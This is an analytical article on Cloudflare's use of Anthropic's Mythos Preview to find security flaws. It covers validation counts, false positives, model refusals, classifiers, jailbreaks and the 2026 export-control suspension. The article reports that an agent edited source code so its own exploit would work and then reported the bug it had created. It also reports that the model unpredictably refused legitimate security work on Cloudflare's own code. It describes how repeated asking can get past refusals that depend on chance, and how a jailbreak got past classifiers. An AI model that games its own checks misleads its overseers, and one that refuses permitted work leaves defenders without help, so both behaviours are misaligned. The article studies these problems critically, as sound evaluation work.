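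Sanderson and colleagues made no comparison with Mythos Preview and did not mention chains of flaws. Cloudflare's staff also check the output before a customer sees it, so the results will depend on people as well as the model and the harness. In November OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT‑6 Cyber, but Cloudflare is not known to have moved the service to it.

### What would separate the two

A fair test would run several models through several harnesses, in every combination, on the same version of the same code. One harness should be plain and not adapted to any model, and each model should also get a harness tuned to its strengths, as Mythos Preview did. The safeguards would have to be off for all the models or for none. Each combination would need the same budget and several runs, because results vary between runs. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, an average run found between 68%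 and 91% of what the same model found in two runs.

The scoring should count flaws found, flaws triggered and chains completed separately. Some runs should also start by giving every model the same confirmed flaws, so that a model that missed a flaw it needed is not mistaken for one that cannot build a chain. If Mythos Preview completed chains in the plain harness and the others failed even in harnesses made for them, the credit would belong to the model. If the others caught up once they had a suitable harness, Cloudflare's engineers would deserve much more of the credit.

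Such a test would be expensive. Galea Curmi and Wilde tried their different versions of the harness on only four of their 24 combinations because testing them all would have cost too much. But Cloudflare already has a harness that lets it swap models and a database of confirmed findings, and it could publish the counts without describing any flaws.

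## How findings were checked and how many survived

By 18 June 2026, Cloudflare's harness had reported 20,799 suspected flaws. At half an hour each, one person would need more than 10,000 hours to read all the reports, or five to six years of full-time work. After several rounds of checking, and after another harness had added some findings, 7,245 remained for engineers to act on. Cloudflare has not said how many chains of flaws its agents completed.

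### Where the false positives come from

In May Cloudflare named two main causes of noise: the programming language of the code and the habits of the model.

Cloudflare consistently saw more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages such as C and C++, though it gave no rates. These languages let programmers manage memory directly, so a mistake can make a program read or write past the end of a block of memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors.

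A likely reason is that harmless C code can look dangerous on its own. Suppose a function in the date library copies a date into a twenty-character buffer without checking the date's length. This is a flaw only if another part of the program can pass the function a longer date. An agent that overlooks a length check in another file will report a flaw that isn't there. But Cloudflare could hardly ignore such reports, since Cloudbleed was a real error of this type.

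The other cause, which would exist in any programming language, is the way models report bugs. A good human researcher says how confident they are in a finding, but in Cloudflare's experience a model doesn't. A model asked for bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not". Reports hedged with words like "possibly" and "potentially" vastly outnumbered the solid ones. Cloudflare considered reporting such guesses reasonable in a tool for exploring code but ruinous in a queue of work, because each guess takes time or computing power to dismiss. The harness's deliberate over-reporting adds to the noise.

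Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview hedged less than other models did and gave clearer steps for reproducing a flaw, so the engineers needed less work to decide whether to fix or dismiss a finding. This is the engineers' impression, without a count of hedged findings for each model.

### Proofs that prove nothing

A working proof of concept removes much of the guesswork about whether a flaw is real, but an agent can produce one for a flaw that does not exist. Cloudflare reported in June that an agent "will edit the source code so its own exploit works" and then report the bug it created. In the date library, for example, an agent might delete the line that shortens long dates, enter a long date and show that the program crashes. Only the agent's altered copy of the code would crash this way.

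Cloudflare did not say which model did this, how often it happened or why. The agent had to produce a working exploit and could change the files, and changing them is often the easiest way to get one, so it may not have meant to deceive anyone.

Other proofs ran on the real code but did not reveal a meaningful security problem. An agent would write a test showing that `exec()` runs commands, which is its purpose, and then report a critical vulnerability. Or it would build a working exploit that assumed an implausible attacker. Cloudflare's example of an empty finding is that a user with permission to write to a database can do so.

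### What a hunter has to submit

To weed out such reports, Cloudflare requires each hunter to state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw lets them cross, or which assumption of the program it breaks, before it can file anything. For the date library, the attacker might be any visitor to a website, and the boundary would be the point where the program accepts the date the visitor typed. The database report fails this requirement because a user who already has permission to write crosses no boundary.

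The report format enforces the order of these statements. This probably matters more for a language model than for a person, because a model writes its answer from beginning to end and each part depends on what it has already written. If it had to name the attacker last, the model could settle on a flaw and then make up an attacker to suit it.

Cloudflare counts a finding as confirmed only if it comes with a proposed patch and a proof of concept, which is a test that runs against the original code. Testing the original code rules out flaws that appear only because an agent deleted a safety check while experimenting. Cloudflare wrote that it treats a finding without a working proof as fake, but it seems to have been a little more lenient in practice, because its totals include plausible findings that someone had to reproduce by hand before the engineers would trust them.

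Ordinary code then checks, without using a model, that the files and paths in the report exist and that the test and the patch are in a form the computer can read. These simple checks take very little compute and catch reports about files that a model has made up.

Only then does the validator, which can't file findings of its own, try to disprove the finding.

Anyone can rerun the test to see whether the program still reads from the wrong place in memory. The check on whether the report describes a realistic attacker is weaker because it depends on judgement, which at this stage comes from another agent.

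### A second system with a different model

Findings that survive go to Cloudflare's Vulnerability Validation System, which can accept findings from several harnesses. The system runs on a different model from the one that searches for flaws. Cloudflare reasons that a model with different training will judge a finding independently and be less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

In May, Cloudflare advised using a different model even for the agent that first tries to disprove a finding. In June, it described using one model for the whole discovery harness and another for the validation system. By the June account, the agent that looked for bugs and the agent that first tried to disprove its findings ran on the same model with different instructions, and a different model checked a finding only after it left the harness.

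The validation system first looks for duplicates among its own findings and the tickets Cloudflare's staff had already opened. In June it held 13,841 findings from 145 repositories, which make about 96 million possible pairs, far too many for a model to compare. Ordinary code therefore lists possible duplicates for each finding, based on shared files, functions, trust boundaries and unusual words. An agent reads only that list and decides whether a single fix would resolve several of the findings. If a later search finds a known bug, the system reopens the old record instead of creating a new one.

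Another agent then judges whether the flaw matters on the systems that serve customers. It searches the company's internal wiki, tickets, code history and settings to learn how the affected service runs. It also checks that the bug is still in the latest version of the code and identifies the team responsible for it. Source code alone often can't settle these questions. For example, the date library might contain a real memory error in a feature that every live service has switched off.

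The judging agent separates flaws that an attacker could exploit now from flaws that are real but latent, and from reports that blame the wrong component. Latent flaws are the hardest to handle. For example, an agent that examined the Cloudbleed error in 2016, before it leaked anything, could reasonably have given it a low priority. Cloudflare's categories aren't entirely consistent. Its June post lists latent risks both among the noise that the system filters out and among the less urgent bugs that Cloudflare patches over the following weeks.

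The post calls the second model "unbiased", which is probably too strong. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code and writing about security, so they may well share some blind spots. A second model is still a better check than asking the first one again. Cloudflare could show how much better by publishing how often the two models disagreed and which one a human reviewer found to be right.

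### From 20,799 candidates to 7,245 findings

Cloudflare published the main totals as of 18 June, and subtraction gives the steps between them:

| Step | Change | Findings left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw candidates from the discovery harness | | 20,799 |
| Removed or diverted before the validation system | −8,742 | 12,057 |
| Added by another harness | +1,784 | 13,841 |
| Duplicates | −5,442 | 8,399 |
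| Wrong repository or low risk | −1,154 | 7,245 |

About 58% of the raw candidates survived validation. The validator disproved some of the other 8,742, and the rest repeated a finding from the same harness, needed someone to reproduce them by hand, or went to a separate process. The 8,742 therefore shouldn't all be counted as false positives.

The validation system removed more findings as duplicates than for any other reason. Duplicates made up 39% of the combined pool, even though the harness had already merged many. A duplicate may be a real flaw that several agents found, or one that Cloudflare's staff already knew about. Cloudflare did not say how many of the 5,442 duplicates matched an existing ticket, which would help show how much the search added to what the company already knew.

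The last cut removed 1,154 findings, about 14% of those left after merging. Cloudflare sent some of the removed findings back through the system "where appropriate", because a report filed against the wrong repository may still describe a real bug in the right one.

Cloudflare said the whole process cut the count by roughly 65%, which matches the fall from 20,799 to 7,245. But the final number also includes findings from the other harness, whose raw candidates are not in the starting number. If all 1,784 of that harness's findings were among the 7,245, only 5,461 came from the main harness, a reduction of about 74%. The true reduction for the main harness is between roughly 65% and 74%.

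A single search loses a much smaller share of its findings. Cloudflare described a run on a typical repository that began with about 100 findings and ended with 80 distinct bugs, a loss of about 20%. The lifetime loss is probably higher largely because repeated searches find many of the same bugs again.

In its diagram of the process, Cloudflare then sorts the 7,245 findings by severity and separates flaws that a realistic attacker could trigger in production from less urgent problems, such as configuration errors and risks in software the company depends on. The text gives a proportion only for the typical repository, where about 10 of the 80 bugs were critical or high in severity, or exploitable. Most of the bugs that reached the engineering teams there were worth fixing but not urgent.

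### What the falling rejection rate shows

Over the life of the harness, the share of findings that the first validation step rejected fell from 40% to 11%. The share that Cloudflare calls "high-integrity findings" rose from 35% to 58%. Cloudflare credits the reconnaissance stage, which began giving the hunters better information about the code.

This explanation is plausible, because a hunter with information about where strangers' data enters a program should report fewer impossible attacks. But the rejection rate would also fall if the validator became more lenient, and it could fall if the hunters became better at writing convincing reports. The harness rewrites the instructions for later tasks based on earlier rejections, which may lead hunters to avoid real mistakes or only to avoid whatever the validator tends to notice.

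The rise in good findings does not settle whether the hunters improved, because the same validation step determines which findings count as good. Security engineers could settle it by judging a random sample of accepted and rejected findings from an early month and a late one, without knowing how the validator had classified them. If the validator was equally accurate in both months, the hunters had improved.

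If the validator's rejection rate stayed between 11% and 40% throughout, it disproved between about 2,300 and 8,300 of the 20,799 candidates. This range is too wide to be of much use for estimating the false-positive rate, and it leaves out any errors the validator missed.

The more useful rate for the engineers who receive the findings would be the share of the 7,245 that a person checked and found to be wrong. Cloudflare says its main aim is to keep the number of unconfirmed findings that reach people as close to zero as possible, but it did not report how many findings the engineering teams sent back.

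### The total that Anthropic published in May

Anthropic's progress report of 22 May credited Cloudflare with finding 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were of high or critical severity. This figure and the June total are counts of different things, so the difference of 5,245 between them is not the number of additional flaws found in those four weeks.

The two totals cover different code. Anthropic's May figure of 2,000 bugs was for Cloudflare's "critical-path systems", when Cloudflare had described searching just over fifty repositories. The June total covered 145. Dividing each total by the number of repositories gives about 40 bugs per repository in May and 50 findings per repository in June. The comparison is crude because repositories vary greatly in size and the 2,000 bugs may not have come from all fifty, but it suggests that much of the growth could be due to searching more code.

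The two companies may also have counted different things. Cloudflare's 7,245 "actionable findings" include configuration errors and risky dependencies, which Anthropic may not have counted as bugs. Anthropic also did not say which checks its 2,000 had been through, and a single check can change the total a lot. In June, removing duplicates cut the number of findings from 13,841 to 8,399.

The count of 400 serious bugs is similarly uncertain, because Anthropic did not say whether a person or a model had rated them. In Anthropic's own search of open-source software, human reviewers checked flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for only 62.4% of them. If a model also rated Cloudflare's bugs, human review might well lower the count.

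Anthropic presented the May figure as a result of using Mythos Preview, but the June total can't be credited to that model alone because the system used more than one. Cloudflare did not break the findings down by model or say when its lifetime count began. Another harness supplied up to 1,784 of the 7,245 findings, so Mythos Preview may have found most of the total or a minority.

Anthropic also reported that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. It gave neither rate and did not say who the testers were, although the strength of the claim depends heavily on that. Some years before this test, Cloudflare ran a scheme that let anyone report a flaw and at first rewarded valid reports with a T-shirt. Cloudflare later said that only 158 of the 1,197 reports (13%) had been valid, which it attributed partly to its own failure to help researchers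 understand its products.

A model could beat that record and still be wrong most of the time. The claim is impressive if Cloudflare's team was thinking of experienced professionals it pays to test its systems. The 11% rejection rate doesn't help decide between these readings, because it measures how often one agent disagreed with another, before any person had seen the finding.

### What readers wanted to know

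Cloudflare's post of 18 May contained no counts of flaws, and many readers noticed. In a long thread about the post on the discussion site Hacker News, one reader complained, "No hard numbers. Not comparatively, not in isolation." Another asked how many vulnerabilities the model had found and how many were real. A third thought the severity of the worst flaws was the most important thing to know, but accepted that Cloudflare probably did not want to discuss it.

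The later figures show roughly how many findings the system produced and how many it discarded. Cloudflare deserves credit for publishing the large number of discarded reports as well as the flattering final total. Cloudflare says each confirmed finding came with a test that fails on the original code, which is better evidence than a model's opinion. But readers have to take its word for this because the tests are not public.

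The 7,245 findings passed checks by two models and a set of automatic tests, which only partly answers how many were real. On severity, readers have Anthropic's figure of 400 and a rough proportion of one urgent bug in eight for a typical repository, but no description of the worst flaw. The complaint about comparisons remains unanswered, because neither company has published counts for Mythos Preview and another model on the same Cloudflare code.

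Some security specialists also had trouble with the figures in Anthropic's report on the wider programme. Bruce Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Adam Shostack, who writes about anticipating attacks on software, called the numbers "hard to make sense of" on the Shostack + Friends Blog and drew a diagram to clarify them.

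Shostack calculated a true-positive rate of about 17% for Anthropic's open-source search by dividing 3,900 by 23,019. This is misleading because the 3,900 is a projection of the high and critical flaws that reviewers would confirm, while the 23,019 includes suspected flaws of every severity. Among the serious-looking findings that reviewers had checked, 90.6% were valid. Cloudflare's totals don't give a true-positive rate either. Dividing 7,245 by 20,799 gives 35%, but many of the excluded reports were duplicates of real bugs.

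### Flaws that the search missed

These figures cover only what the agents reported. Cloudflare gives no false-negative rate, the share of real flaws its system missed. Calculating one would require a complete list of the flaws in a repository, and nobody has such a list for a large program in live use. Cloudflare therefore calls any claim about this rate "entirely speculative".

Cloudflare knows that the system misses some bugs, because new searches keep finding more. In the early single-session audit, one run caught only about half of what several runs caught. The later harness makes several passes over the code, so one full run may catch a larger share, but Cloudflare has not published the same comparison for it.

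Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the number of bugs in code can be estimated in a similar way. Suppose that two searches find 60 bugs each, with 40 in common, so that together they find 80 different bugs. The second search found 40 of the first search's 60 bugs, or two thirds, so its own 60 bugs should be about two thirds of the total. This gives an estimate of 90 bugs, including 10 that neither search found.

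The method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. In Cloudflare's experience this is false, because single runs favour simple bugs. If two searches both find the easy bugs and miss the subtle ones, their results will overlap heavily and the estimated total will be too low. The estimate would undercount the subtle bugs, which are the ones a skilled attacker might look for.

Cloudflare could measure part of the miss rate by planting flaws in a test copy of its code, or restoring old ones it has fixed, and counting how many the agents find. Its engineers would learn little about kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant, and a model might recognise an old flaw from a public description instead of finding it by reading the code. But the count would give them a more direct measure than coverage for comparing successive versions of the harness.

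The checks may also discard some real flaws. Requiring a working proof can exclude flaws that are difficult to reproduce, such as those that appear only when two events happen at almost the same moment, or only on a machine that the agent doesn't have. An agent can request a missing machine through the wishlist, but no such request is made when a validator wrongly rejects a finding. The more strongly a validator is geared toward disproving findings, the more often it will reject real ones. Cloudflare has not said whether anyone reviews the rejected findings.

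Outside researchers continue to find flaws in Cloudflare's products. On 24 September Cloudflare (2026) described one that researchers at Accomplish had found in Containers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's machines. *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026), an article on the security news site The Hacker News, reports that customers could read data that other accounts' deleted containers had left on the disks of shared servers. Cloudflare has fixed the flaw. The harness missed it only if it had already searched the code responsible, so the flaw alone is not evidence of how well the search works.

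## When the model refused to help

An agent can also miss a flaw because it refuses to look for it. Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate security work on Cloudflare's own code, and its refusals were hard to predict. Cloudflare concluded that a model's refusals are too inconsistent to make it safe for general use. Over the next five months, Anthropic tried to release similar models more widely, which was a rough test of that conclusion.

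### Refusals and safeguards

A company can train a language model to decline dangerous requests. The model produces these refusals in the same way as everything else it writes. The company can also put safeguards around the model. A common one is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous, though a well-disguised request may still get past it.

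The company can switch off a classifier for one customer and leave it on for another, but it can't do this so easily with refusals, because the tendency to refuse is part of the model.

According to the system card, Anthropic monitored Project Glasswing members' work with classifiers meant to detect three kinds of use: work that is almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; riskier work with some honest uses, such as developing exploits; and common work with some potential for harm, such as detecting vulnerabilities. The classifiers did not block any of this work, because Anthropic had vetted the members. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and much of the second.

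With no classifier blocking Cloudflare's work, the refusals its engineers saw must have come from the model.

### What Cloudflare found

Cloudflare called these refusals "organic" and thought they had emerged in the model much as its hacking skill had. Anthropic may have intended some of them, since it trains models to decline dangerous requests.

The refusals were inconsistent. Equivalent requests could get opposite answers depending on how and when the engineers presented them, and the same request could get different answers in different runs. The variation between runs is unsurprising, because a language model's output is partly random. Cloudflare did not say how often the model refused.

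A safety boundary that depends on chance is weak against anyone who can keep trying. If a model refuses a dangerous request nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who asks 22 times has about a 90% chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a company may notice the repetition and close the account, but it needs a safeguard outside the model to notice.

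Cloudflare's engineers were making honest requests, so they learned how often the model refused legitimate work but not how often it would help a criminal. A model could respond inconsistently to honest requests and still reliably refuse openly malicious ones. But a criminal has little reason to be openly malicious, because a request to find flaws in code can look the same whoever sends it.

Unpredictable refusals also hinder defenders. If one hunter in twenty declined its task, a run of 200 tasks would leave ten unfinished, and the engineers would have to notice and repeat them. A refusal to write a proof of concept could do more harm, because Cloudflare does not count a finding as confirmed without one. In one case the model confirmed several serious memory flaws, then declined to write a demonstration. Refusals may even hurt defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only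 one usable flaw while a defender wants to check everything.

Cloudflare concluded that the refusals are real but too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary, and that any model this capable needs further safeguards before general release. Anthropic had already said at the April launch that it would need better ways to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer such models widely. On 22 May, four days after Cloudflare's post, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

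### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Eighteen days later, on 9 June, Anthropic decided it had them and released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which came with classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was for vetted users. Members who had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5.

When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user is told. The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model.

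Anthropic tested the classifiers against jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing under a public reward scheme, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial trial. Anthropic said at the launch that preventing them completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help with this.

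The classifiers were more reliable partly because they blocked more legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as finding vulnerabilities, and many that are probably harmless. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work.

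Anthropic reported that users triggered the classifiers in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. An engineer doing what Cloudflare did would have triggered them far more often, and would probably have needed Mythos 5.

### The government's order

Both models were available for three days. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US Commerce Department placed them under export controls, which restrict who may receive a sensitive product. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export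 controls on a particular frontier model.

The government's stated concern was foreign espionage and attack. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Anthropic in a letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had acted after hearing of a jailbreak from another company and failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the technology locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

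Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April for a similar reason, to give defenders time. It had also warned in May that such a model could cause severe harm without strong safeguards. If officials had reason to think the safeguards had failed, a short pause would do much less harm than a successful attack on critical systems. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who had little sympathy for a company that describes its product as a munition: "eventually a government takes you at your word."

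In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no company can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling a model over one would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

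The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the order. Officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted in June that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis, which made these accounts hard to check.

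Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The administration said the order was unrelated to that dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

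### How serious was the bypass?

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same material and reported that several could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

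This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, since someone with more time might have used it to get more. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and neither side has published the report. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

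The government relented in two steps. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners". According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could approve its users.

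On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. Without an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government had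 no shared way to decide whether the Amazon finding justified a recall.

These events support Cloudflare's claim that a general release needs more than the model's own refusals. But the added safeguards did not provide complete protection either, and they too blocked legitimate work.

The suspension probably did not interrupt Cloudflare's use of Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Still, on 18 June, when the newer models had been unavailable for six days, Cloudflare published its advice to keep the model replaceable.

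### Access for people Anthropic has checked

A classifier often can't determine from a request alone whether a defender or an attacker sent it, so Anthropic's later changes relied more on limiting what users receive and checking who they are.

In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a tool that returns findings and suggested patches. Customers never give the model instructions directly. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this was much safer than direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model.

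On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which since the spring had given approved security professionals models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
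| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attempts to break into systems, developing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

All three tiers include Mythos models as well as Anthropic's less restricted ones. Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things. Applicants must prove their identity and meet security requirements, and Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic also weighs the risk that an organisation will pass the abilities on or be forced to, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

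Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for current models, so Cloudflare presumably has the fewest restrictions available. For a new applicant, work like Cloudflare's could fall under both of the first two tiers. Defense Access covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, while developing an exploit requires Red Team Access. A proof of concept can count as either. Approval covers a company's own code by default, and offering the work to customers requires a separate application.

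According to the help page, the model may refuse permitted work even for approved users, or a classifier may block it, while Anthropic refines its safeguards.

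## How the results compare with other tests of the model

Cloudflare was one of many organisations that tried Mythos Preview, and several others published their results. Some ran it on real code, as Cloudflare did, and others on prepared tests. They mostly agree that the model was unusually good at exploiting flaws, but disagree about how much better it was at finding them.

### Firefox

The largest published result for a single product is for Mozilla's Firefox browser. *The zero-days are numbered*, which Mozilla published on 21 April, announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

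The twelvefold rise between the two releases can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone, because both changed. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic sent Mozilla the first set of bugs in February. Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Using Opus 4.6, the new harness was already finding serious flaws before Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better harness.

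The figures for April allow a slightly better comparison. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla found another 111 itself. Roughly a third of these were bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in other releases, a third were found by other models in the same harness, and a third came from other methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 bugs and the other models about 37. But the other models had already had weeks to find the easier bugs, and Mozilla did not publish how much computing each model used.

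Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, not that anyone has written an exploit. Mozilla generally doesn't try to exploit its bugs, and instead assumes that a determined attacker could exploit certain kinds of crash. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, which limits what the code inside can reach, so an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take over the browser. The 271 flaws are therefore good evidence that the model can find flaws, but only weak evidence that it can exploit them.

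Cloudflare rejected proofs that worked only because the agent had edited the source code. But Mozilla let the model edit Firefox when it was looking for a way out of the sandbox, as long as the edited code ran only inside the sandbox. Mozilla could allow this because the search assumes that an attacker already controls what runs inside the sandbox, and the edits simulate that control.

Mozilla also disclosed much more than Cloudflare. It published twelve of the underlying bug reports, including one on a 15-year-old flaw and another on a 20-year-old flaw. Its logs also showed that the model repeatedly tried an escape route that outside researchers had used in recent years, but failed because of an earlier change to Firefox's design.

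Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, but every bug it had seen was one they could also have found. Mozilla was working with Anthropic and had an obvious reason to present the discovery of many flaws in its own browser as good news. Still, it had to write and ship a fix for each flaw, which is a bigger commitment than giving a favourable quotation.

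### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a good result, ran the largest search itself, on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the time of Anthropic's May report, Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to deserve a high or critical rating, so the model had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws.

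During the scan, the model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt connections, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. An attacker could have used the exploit to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The developers have since patched the flaw.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the scan. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and accepted 94.2% of those they reviewed. The dashboard mixes Mythos Preview's findings with those of newer and older Claude models, so the higher rate doesn't show that Mythos Preview improved. Candidates that looked serious had priority for review, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

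The dashboard's definition of a valid finding is also broad. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that a project's maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests the number of patches, 629 as of that date, as a more reliable but slower measure.

For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash on its dashboard, a short fingerprint computed from the details. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match. The dashboard had 7,349 entries in November. Cloudflare could usefully publish fingerprints of its 7,245 findings too. They would show that nobody had rewritten the findings afterwards, though not that the flaws were real.

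### One flaw in curl

The best-known disappointing result comes from curl, a data transfer tool with over twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it. Instead, someone who already had access ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report on 6 May.

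The Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools, which had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that this was only one repository and that the model might do much better on others. He also liked the rest of the report, which described about twenty ordinary bugs well and had hardly any false alarms.

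Stenberg does not compete with Anthropic, though a short list of flaws reflects well on curl, which he has led for almost thirty years. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, many in the industry took the result as a sign of curl's strong security rather than the model's weakness. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) partly accepted this and pointed out that curl's security came from decades of relentless work.

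But curl still had many vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 of them, including one serious enough to bring the release forward. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Some may have entered the code after the May scan, but it seems very unlikely that most did, so the scan probably missed many.

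How the person ran the scan may partly explain this. Helper agents read the files, and the main session checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source. Cloudflare and Mozilla had their agents run code to test suspected flaws, and both considered this essential. Cloudflare also found that a single session misses a lot. The curl result is a fair test of what a busy maintainer could expect from one report in May, but it doesn't show much about what the model could do in a harness like Cloudflare's.

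In November curl received a second, much longer report, this time from Anthropic's own scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so the results can't be credited to Mythos Preview. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the verdicts on all 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

| curl's verdict | May, Mythos Preview | November, model not stated |
|---|---:|---:|
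| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

In one of the November cases the report had the matter backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

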